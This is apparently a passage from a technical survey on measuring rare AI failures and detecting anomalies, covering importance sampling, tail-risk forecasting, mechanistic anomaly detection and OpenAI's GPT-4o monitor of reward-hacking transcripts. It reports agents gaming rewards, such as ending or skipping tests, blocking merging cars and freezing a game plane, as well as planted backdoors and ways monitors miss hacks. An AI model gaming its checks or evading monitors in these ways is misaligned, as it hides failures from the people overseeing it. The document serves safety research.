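It therefore helps to spread the reading over many tasks. If the tester knows that tasks come in different types, sampling separately from each type (stratified sampling) can help much more.

Suppose there are ten types of task, and one of them, tasks with internet access, makes up 1% of all episodes. The agent fails in 1 in 1,000 of those and never fails elsewhere, so the overall rate is again 1 in 100,000. A simple random sample needs 300,000 episodes to include 3,000 with internet access. Taking 3,000 episodes from each type gives the same 95% chance of seeing a failure with only 30,000 episodes. The tester can then estimate the overall rate by multiplying each type's failure rate by its share of all episodes and adding the results. Three failures among the 3,000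 episodes with internet access give 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

If the failure were equally common in every type, stratifying wouldn't help find it. The 30,000 episodes would have a 26% chance of including a failure no matter how the tester divided them.

Failures seem to cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated around 100,000 versions of each of several arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. On other problems, a single value accounted for 81% of one model's failures and 86% of another's. But probably no one would have made "problems containing 2/7" a task type in advance.

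Kim and colleagues use software to find such patterns. It tests a random batch, notes which values occur in the failures, makes those values more likely in the next batch, and repeats this ten times. In the best case, this reduced the number of tests needed for a precise estimate by a factor of 156. In the other cases, the reduction ranged from none to a factor of about 17. The method needs some failures before it can locate more, so it is little help when a tester can run 100,000 episodes without seeing one.

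### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for rare failures by using failures from earlier in training. They tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The tester could choose the shape of the track or the body's initial pose at the start of each episode.

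The trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Its whole training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes, so even a test as long as the training would yield only two or three falls, far too few to learn a pattern from. But the agent had fallen much more often while it was still learning, and those falls were already on record. The researchers used them as follows:

1. They collected the starting conditions and outcome of each training episode, along with how far training had progressed and how much random noise the software had added to the agent's actions. They left out the earliest episodes, when the agent failed very often.
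2. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. To test the current agent, they generated 1,000 random tracks (or 10,000 random poses) and ran only the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
4. They repeated the third step until the agent failed.

This saves effort because making a prediction takes much less work than running an episode. The method still works when the predicted probabilities are far too high, as long as the conditions that were hardest for the weaker agents are still among the hardest for the current one.

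| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Typical saving in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, guided search (including training the predictor) | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

These are medians over five agents of each kind. The time savings are smaller (factors of 27 and 61), mostly because the predictor takes time to train. They would be larger for a physical robot or a car with a safety driver, where each episode is expensive.

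The researchers also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. On the humanoid, this typically took 10,000 episodes to find a fall, far fewer than random testing but about 300 times as many as the predictor. It found no falls for one of the five humanoid agents, which had learned to cope with the exact poses that used to make it fall but still fell from others.

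Guided testing can also help a developer choose between checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 checkpoints of a humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The checkpoint the researchers picked with guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one they would have expected to pick with random testing. Reliability didn't improve steadily during training, so taking the latest checkpoint would have been a poor choice.

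### Correcting for the choice of tests

A tester who runs only the hardest tracks will see plenty of crashes, but the crash rate on those tracks is much higher than the rate in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. If a starting condition x occurs with probability P(x) in ordinary use and the tester chooses it with probability Q(x), a failure there counts as

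P(x) / Q(x)

failures instead of one. The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

This estimate is unbiased because Q(x) cancels out of the average contribution of each x. The tester chooses x with probability Q(x), the agent fails there with probability f(x), and the failure counts as P(x)/Q(x). The product of the three is P(x)f(x), which is exactly what x contributes to the ordinary failure rate.

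In the earlier example, tasks with internet access made up 1% of episodes, and the agent failed in 1 in 1,000 of those episodes. If a tester devotes half of 10,000 tests to these tasks, about five of the 5,000 will fail. Each failure is weighted by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictor is poor, as long as every condition where the agent could fail has some chance of being selected. But a poor predictor makes the estimate erratic. If the agent also failed once in the other half of the tests, that failure would count as 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and raise the estimate to about 21 in 100,000.

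For this reason, when estimating a failure rate, Uesato and colleagues generated conditions at random and accepted each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, rather than concentrating on the hardest conditions. A track with 100 times the predicted risk was only ten times as likely to be tested. They proved that this choice gives the least variable estimate if the predictions are right.

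Random testing needed 11,000 driving episodes and 510,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The guided method needed 750 and 15,000, about 14 times fewer for driving and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate requires accounting for all the ways the agent fails.

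### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, showed that a developer can learn from a thousand test queries even if none of them causes a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The researchers call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. It shows how close each query came to causing a failure.

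Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
3. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of that share.
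4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. If the underlying distribution meets fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale.

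Here is an invented example. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the last two are forecasts.

| Share of queries at or above this score | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

The worst query in the test produced a failure about once in 90 attempts. The worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce one about once in five attempts.

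The researchers tested the method on queries that sought dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The average absolute error in the probability was below 0.02, so the large relative errors were mostly among very small probabilities. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they might lead a developer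 to release a model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute, but a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. A smaller test sampled hundreds of full answers per query. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Even if the riskiest query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer, the combined risk across many queries can be high. If a million queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one almost certainly will. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

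The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the test includes the kinds that turn out to be most dangerous. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60.

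A rare kind of prompt can easily make extrapolation from a test set fail. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the line fitted to it described only the more ordinary prompts. A better fitting method wouldn't help if the ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

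Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast, training it so that its risk on the rare prompts fell closer to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in this experiment and 14 in a simulated navigation task. However, they tested only kinds of prompt they had trained on, and they warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer.

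### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

Estimating how likely a query is to elicit a failure through repeated sampling can take thousands of answers to that query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most probable next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

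To reduce the number of answers needed, the researchers made a less safe version of the model. They took the average difference between its internal states on unsafe and safe examples and added a multiple of that difference as it wrote. They then sampled harmful answers from this version and used importance weights to estimate how often the original would produce them. The resulting estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also found that harmless changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording gives little information about the others.

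Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of the model, but they mix its word probabilities with the original model's in different proportions. They measure how often the mixture fails when it is mostly the less safe model, then extrapolate the trend to estimate how often the original fails.

Reichherzer and colleagues need only two checkpoints of the same model to estimate how often it fails, one from before some safety training and one from after. They calculate how the training changed the probability of each word, then reverse that change and exaggerate it until failures are common. They then use a single batch of about 1,000 labelled runs and a few thousand unlabelled ones to estimate both the failure rate at that point and the slope of the trend back to the real checkpoints. Of 41 estimates, for rates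 as low as a few in 100,000, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. The result is impressive, but all 41 estimates involved short pieces of code written by versions of one small model.

### Failures of a new kind

A guided search looks where something has failed before, so it may miss new kinds of failure in the current system. Training makes this more likely because it removes the old failures and leaves the others. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the current agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier agents.

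A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives the example of a developer who wants to know how often a model insults its users. A less safe version of the model constantly calls them numbskulls but almost never buffoons. The model under test says "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Extending the trend from the less safe version gives a rate of one insult in a million replies, but the true rate is eleven times higher.

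Reichherzer and colleagues measured this effect by checking what share of the target model's failures, matched as exact programs, also appeared among the failures they had induced. When at least 90% did, the importance-weighted estimates from their batch were within 40% of the direct count. In one case where none did, the estimate was 77 times too low. In another, a single failure with a very large weight made it 11 times too high. Extending the trend worked much better in those two cases, but gave an estimate eight times too low in a third. A tester wouldn't know which of these situations applied, because finding out requires a large collection of the target model's real failures.

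One way to avoid the mismatch is to sample only from the model under test. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method tracks the model's internal state as it writes and uses more of the sampling budget to continue partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. It depends on the internal state showing some sign of the failure in advance.

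The usual reply to the objection is to keep part of the testing random. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided tests side by side, and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. At worst, this takes twice as many episodes as random testing alone. Kim and colleagues drew 10%, 30% or 50% of their tests from the original distribution, and in most cases the share made little difference to the saving. The main exception was their best result, where the saving fell from 156-fold with a 10% random share to 83-fold with 50%.

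Random tests also limit how much one unexpected failure can distort the estimate. If at least a tenth of all tests are random, the tester chooses every condition at least a tenth as often as it occurs in ordinary use, so no single failure can count as more than ten failures in the estimate.

But random tests are no better at finding a new kind of failure just because guided tests are running beside them. With a budget of 300,000 episodes, and guided tests that miss the new kind entirely, the chances of finding it are:

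| Share of tests that are random | New failure in 1 in 100,000 episodes | New failure in 1 in a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 50% | 78% | 14% |
| 10% | 26% | 3% |

Choosing 10% of test episodes at random adds little work and gives good protection against new failures that are fairly common, but weak protection against very rare ones. Even if every episode were chosen at random, a test of this size would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million episodes. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of possible inputs may be too large to search thoroughly by any method, and calls for ways to estimate the risk without finding an input that causes a failure.

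Random sampling can also miss new kinds of failure. The sample may well include one, but the person or monitor examining that episode may check only for known kinds and so overlook it.

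## Anomaly detection: comparing a trained policy with a trusted one

In anomaly detection, the developer picks a system, or a set of episodes, already known to be good, measures how much new behaviour differs from it, and investigates the largest differences. This doesn't require a list of known failures, and the developer hopes that a failure nobody thought of will still look unusual.

### Flawed rewards and sudden shifts

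Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, turned this idea into a test for reinforcement learning. They first produced reward hacking on purpose. In four simulations, they wrote down what a designer would really want (the true reward) and trained agents on something slightly different. They tried nine flawed rewards, including these four:

| Simulation | True reward | Flawed training reward | What larger models learned |
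|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Short journeys | High average speed | To stop cars from merging |
| COVID policy | Low health, economic and political costs | The same, without political costs | To impose restrictions before people could see a need for them |
| Insulin dosing | Low cost to the patient | Low health risk | To give more insulin, costing more than it saved |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Points | Surviving with little shooting | To fly better, which also earned more points |

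In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a few cars among many that imitate human drivers, and its training reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small models learned to merge onto the motorway, but large ones learned to stop on the ramp, which can raise the average. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway slow down to let one more in, and all 21 travel at 25 metres a second. If the merging car stops on the ramp instead and the others speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.6, even though one car never arrives.

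Larger models did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the change was sudden. At a certain model size, the training reward jumped, the true reward fell sharply and the agent's behavior visibly changed. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A developer extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

These transitions occurred between models of different sizes, so they are weaker evidence about what happens within one training run. Pan and colleagues did vary training length in Riverraid, using another flawed reward. The flawed and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward declined.

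The flawed rewards usually had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even in the behaviour of fully trained agents, so checking the correlation in advance would have been falsely reassuring.

### The distance between two policies

In real traffic or a real epidemic, the true reward may be observable only occasionally. Pan and colleagues therefore set a task, called Polynomaly, in which a detector has to identify bad policies without it. The detector gets one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized model that people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. It scores each unknown policy as follows:

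1. It runs the unknown policy for several episodes, 5 in traffic and 32 in the COVID simulation.
2. At regular steps, it also gives the current situation to the trusted policy and records the probability that each policy assigns to each action. Only the unknown policy's actions take effect.
3. It calculates the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. It combines the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

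One of the distances is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all actions of P log₂(P/M). With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when the policies agree exactly and 1 when they have no action in common.

The COVID policy has three possible actions each day. Here is an invented example for a single day:

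| Action | Trusted policy | Tested policy | Average | Trusted term | Tested term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten restrictions | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.200 | 0.565 |
| Keep them | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.542 | −0.264 |
| Loosen them | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.342 | 0.301 |

The divergence is the average of 0.342 and 0.301, or about 0.32. The other measure, which Pan and colleagues call the Hellinger distance, is half the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all actions. For the same two policies it is about 0.24.

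The way the detector combines these distances can change which policy looks worse. Suppose the tested policy agrees with the trusted one on 190 of 200 days and differs by 0.32 on the other ten. Its mean distance is 0.016 and its range is 0.32. A harmless policy that differs by 0.05 every day has a mean of 0.05 and a range of zero, so it looks worse than the tested policy if the detector uses the mean, but better if it uses the range.

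Pan and colleagues scored their detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Task (kind of flaw in the reward) | Policies (bad ones) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic (wrong weights) | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
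| Merging traffic (speed measured only near the merge) | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic (speed instead of journey time) | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck (wrong weights) | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID (political costs left out) | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task. In the COVID task, the range worked far better than the mean, possibly because the bad policies differed from the trusted one mainly in a few early decisions. But a developer without labelled failures could not tell which detector to use. The samples are also very small. With six bad policies and seven acceptable ones, there are only 42 pairs to rank, so 88.1% means the detector ranked 37 of them correctly.

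Comparing actions also has a more basic weakness, because two policies can choose nearly the same actions and still end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) addresses this problem in the context of preventing reward hacking. Suppose the trusted policy never takes some irreversible action, and the tested policy takes it with a probability of 1% at each step. The divergence is only about 0.005 per step, but over the 270 steps of a traffic episode, the chance of taking the action at least once is 93%.

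Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. They trained agents in several of Pan and colleagues' simulations, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Agents did better on the true reward when the penalty was based on occupancy measures than when it was based on action probabilities.

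### Distances inside a language model

Developers already track a distance of this kind for language models, usually the KL divergence between the model in training and the model it started from. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why this misses failures. The divergence adds up every change in word probabilities, whatever the change means, so a flattering tone can earn a lot of reward while barely affecting the total.

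Mechanistic anomaly detection instead uses the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing a text. They might reveal when a model gives an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of a set of names such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another set, such as Bob. For addition, city populations and other topics, they gave the detector only easy questions with names from Alice's set. It then had to pick out the questions with names from Bob's set among harder questions, all with new names.

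One of their main measures was the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

h is the list of activations for the new case, μ is their average over the trusted cases, and Σ describes how much each activation normally varies and how they vary together. If the activations vary independently, the formula divides each one's deviation from its average by the usual size of that deviation, then combines the results. A deviation of 6 in an activation that usually varies by 3 counts as 2, and a deviation of 2 in one that usually varies by 0.5 counts as 4. Together they give a distance of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5.

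The table gives the AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the detectors they tried:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

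The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but no detector worked on every task with both models. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule for three of the other five topics, so there was little to detect. But detection was also poor for populations and for positive and negative texts, where Llama had learned the rule.

The data had two problems. In an earlier version, every normal question included the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name and ignoring the reasoning. When Johnston and colleagues used more names, scores fell or stayed the same on all but one task. In the science questions, nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one, so normal behaviour on the hard questions also looked unfamiliar.

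Detectors based on activations mostly agreed with one another. Detectors based on how much each part of the model affected its answer gave partly independent information, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the scores. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how each one affects the model's loss on the new output and on a set of trusted examples. If the same internal process produced the new output and the trusted examples, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that a different process produced the new output.

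In one test, the researchers trained a small language model to give a hostile reply whenever the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55, and the new method had 0.98. The new method also worked on a model whose activations had been disguised, where the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.66. These are large improvements, but the researchers had planted the behaviours, and the method takes much more computing. They suggest first using a detector that needs little computing, then running the more demanding one only on the cases it flags.

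Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a case closer to everyday monitoring. Their agent handled simulated airline and shop customers, and it often gave up politely, leaving the task unfinished without producing an error. They measured how far its activations at each step were from the average over successful runs, and scored each run by its largest distance. This simple score detected failures better than an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the same activations with labelled failures.

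Anomaly detection had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that assumed longer runs were more likely to have failed. Its AUROC dropped to 0.62 on failures with no outward signs.

About 90% of the runs in this test were failures. If only one run in a thousand failed, about 99% of the monitor's flags would be false even if it caught every failure, because its threshold is set to flag 10% of good runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first.

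### The Cluster Separation Index

The methods so far evaluate individual outputs or finished policies. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measurement that developers can follow during training. It applies to models trained with a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they prefer. The model in training can learn to exploit errors in those predictions.

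Miao and colleagues' own reward model, InfoRM, has to compress each answer into a short internal description that keeps what matters to human preferences and discards the rest. Its training maximises

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where X is the pair of answers, S is the internal description and Y is the human choice. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, and β sets how strongly the training penalises irrelevant detail. In this compressed space, answers that exploited the reward model tended to lie far from the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning.

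The Cluster Separation Index measures this gap in three steps:

1. Sort the current model's answers into clusters in the compressed space and find the centre of each cluster.
2. Measure the distance dᵢ from each centre to the nearest answer from before reinforcement learning.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in its cluster, nᵢ, and add up the results: CSI = Σ nᵢdᵢ.

For example, if 1,000 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 100. If 50 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 8, the index becomes 950 × 0.1 + 50 × 8, or 495.

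In a run that used an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700, just as the outliers appeared, and stayed high. It remained much lower in a run that used InfoRM. A developer could use such a jump as a signal to stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint.

To check whether the outliers were failures, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify exploitative answers from a description of common patterns, such as excessive caution, ignoring the request and meaningless repetition. Although the index needs no list of known failures, this check relied on one, so it provides little evidence about whether the index detects unfamiliar kinds. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index has some delay, requires running the model on test questions, and had been tried only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

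*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaced the index with the share of answers whose Mahalanobis distance would occur less than 1% of the time among answers from before reinforcement learning. This share is easier to interpret because a healthy run should score about 1%. The pattern held for four models and 15 datasets, but the outliers did not show up in the internal space of an ordinary reward model, so a developer has to train the information-theoretic one, at least for measurement.

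### When change is the purpose of training

All these methods require a trusted baseline. Naagarajan and Streif found that only one of the model families they tried succeeded at the customer-service tasks often enough to provide one. If a system is learning to do something no earlier system could do, there may be no good runs to compare it with. Keenan and colleagues' method has a stricter requirement, because its trusted examples must have acceptable outputs and also come from normal internal processes.

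Comparing a new system with a baseline also misses any fault the two share. For example, a training error let Anthropic's reward code read the model's reasoning in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Using Opus 4.6, the older model, as the trusted baseline could have made the error's effects look normal.

Anomaly detection is also difficult because a developing system is supposed to change. In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger models learned to steer around enemies, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents instead found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. Both kinds of agent survived with little shooting, and both would differ from a less skilled trusted policy that survived by shooting enemies.

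A large distance would be a good reason to look at either agent, but it could not show which one had failed. The game score or a person watching one episode could identify the failure, because a plane that never moves passes no checkpoints. Distinguishing a new skill from a failure requires evidence about the result that the training reward does not already contain.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this. Two training runs can have the same tasks, automatic grader and random choices, and differ only in whether all the answers the grader accepts are correct. Because training responds only to the grader, both runs produce the same answers, rewards and updates at every step. A monitor that calculates its verdict from these records alone must reach the same verdict in both runs, so it will be wrong in one of them. Such a monitor can't be guaranteed to be right, but one with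 independent information about the tasks can still do well.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a planned update to a parking service that set off all three of the service's drift detectors. The system raised an alarm ten minutes after the update. The detectors had correctly detected a change, but the change was intentional.

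### Renewing the baseline

After an intended change, an old baseline will keep producing alerts about behaviour that people have already approved. Developers should then update the baseline, but only after checking the new behaviour by some means other than measuring how much it differs from the old. If they update it just because there are too many alerts, the detector could start treating a failure as normal.

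Renewing the baseline automatically and often is even riskier, because the baseline can follow a slow fault and hide it, as a moving average can. In the earlier COVID example, the chance of tightening restrictions might rise from 0.1 to 0.7 over 12 checkpoints, by 0.05 each time, while the chance of keeping them falls by the same amount. If the developer compares each checkpoint with the one before, every divergence is below 0.005, so an alert set at 0.05 never goes off, even though the divergence between the first and last policies is 0.32. If the original policy remains the baseline, the alert goes off at the fifth checkpoint.

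One safeguard is to update the baseline only when a statistical test finds no drift, as *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) does for a medical system. This keeps sudden failures out of the baseline, but drift too slow for the test to detect can still get in. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for anomaly detectors, describes gradual drift as almost indistinguishable from normal behaviour at first and favours methods that add up small deviations over time.

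*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) sets a fixed baseline when an agent is approved. In one simulation, the share of the agent's actions that used low-risk tools later fell from 72% to 26%. Checking each action against the rules found nothing, because the agent broke no rules, but comparing its behavior with the baseline made the change measurable.

If a system is meant to improve, its baseline will eventually need replacing. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "bridge test" at each renewal, comparing the new baseline with the old one on the same measure and the same mix of tasks. If each new baseline may score at most one percentage point below its predecessor, after 12 renewals the latest can be at most 12 points below the first. This limit grows with every renewal and covers only what the developer chose to measure.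 If the mix of tasks changes along the way, the differences can't simply be added together. It therefore makes sense to keep the original baseline and a fixed set of old tasks, and to use those tasks from time to time to compare the latest baseline directly with the original.

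## A language model that reads training transcripts: OpenAI's reward-hacking monitor

An anomaly detector can show that an agent has changed, but finding out whether it learned a skill or a way to game its reward still requires reading what it did. Language models can now do much of that reading. In an early, well-documented case, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the transcripts of a stronger model while that model was still training.

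### The monitor and its instructions

The stronger model belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models of the time, and outperformed both. Its training included coding tasks that rewarded it for adding a missing feature so that every test passed.

GPT-4o was a weaker programmer than the agent it monitored, and nobody had trained it to be a monitor. Its prompt contained the task, the transcript and three questions: whether the agent edited the tests to avoid doing the work, whether it skipped tests or made them pass without writing the feature, and whether it hardcoded part of the program to get through the tests. GPT-4o wrote a short report on these questions and then chose a verdict of hacked or not hacked. This was the first prompt the researchers tried, and it didn't describe any of the specific hacks they later found.

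In this run, two hacks spread to nearly all the training environments, and each caused a spike in the hacking rate until staff patched the bug behind it. One hack ended the test program before all the tests had run. The other raised an exception that made the testing software skip tests.

To measure recall, the researchers needed to know which episodes really contained a hack. Both hacks leave a recognisable line of code, so once the team knew about them, a simple text search could find them throughout the run. The researchers compared three monitors against that search:

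| Monitor | What it read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole transcript | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model | Whole transcript | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

The precision figures are hard to interpret. The prompt covered any kind of hack, but the text search covered only two, so a correct flag on a third kind counted as a false positive. But the two hacks were so common that even a monitor with many false alarms would have had respectable precision.

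GPT-4o-mini often failed to give a verdict, so its low recall may be due more to trouble with long prompts and instructions than to an inability to recognise cheating.

### Why the chain of thought helped

GPT-4o missed 5% of the hacks when it could read the agent's chain of thought and 40% when it could not. The agent often wrote down what it was about to do, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack".

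Baker and colleagues offer an explanation for this frankness. A reasoning model first learns language from human text, so its most useful reasoning is likely to be in ordinary language too. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever reasoning leads to a high reward. As long as the reward does not depend on how the reasoning looks, training does not push the agent to leave its plan out.

Code is more ambiguous than a chain of thought. Many legitimate programs contain a command to exit, so a monitor that sees only the code has to work out that this one will stop the tests. An instruction to skip tests is more obviously suspicious, which is probably why the chain of thought helped less in detecting it. OpenAI expects the chain of thought to help more as agents' actions become more complex, because a deliberate flaw in a very long program would be hard to find from the code alone.

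Baker and colleagues published two cases that the monitor missed. In both, GPT-4o's report mentioned the suspicious behaviour but classified it as acceptable. In one, the agent had also written some correct code, and GPT-4o rated the whole solution as fine. In the other, GPT-4o's report described the skipped tests as covering only optional features. A stricter prompt or a majority vote over several readings might fix such errors, although voting won't help if GPT-4o makes the same mistake on every reading.

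### From unread text to a curve

A verdict on one episode is a yes or a no. The share of episodes flagged at each stage of training is a number, and plotting it gives a curve that a person can take in at a glance. If p is the true share of episodes with a hack, r the monitor's recall and f its false-positive rate, the curve shows

q = rp + f(1 − p)

A developer who knows r and f can solve this for p:

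p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the false-positive rate is 1% and the monitor flags 20% of episodes. The true hacking rate is then about 20% if recall is 95%, but about 32% if recall is 60%.

To see how much recall matters for spotting a new hack, take the earlier toy example, in which a hack starts in 0.1% of episodes and each policy update multiplies its odds by 1.1. Suppose a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate reads 1,000 transcripts per update and sends an alert when the flagged share exceeds about 1.9%, which is three standard deviations above its usual level.

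| Recall | Update at which the expected flagged share crosses the limit | Episodes with the hack by then |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 1.1% |
| 60% | 30 | 1.7% |
| 12% | 48 | 8.9% |

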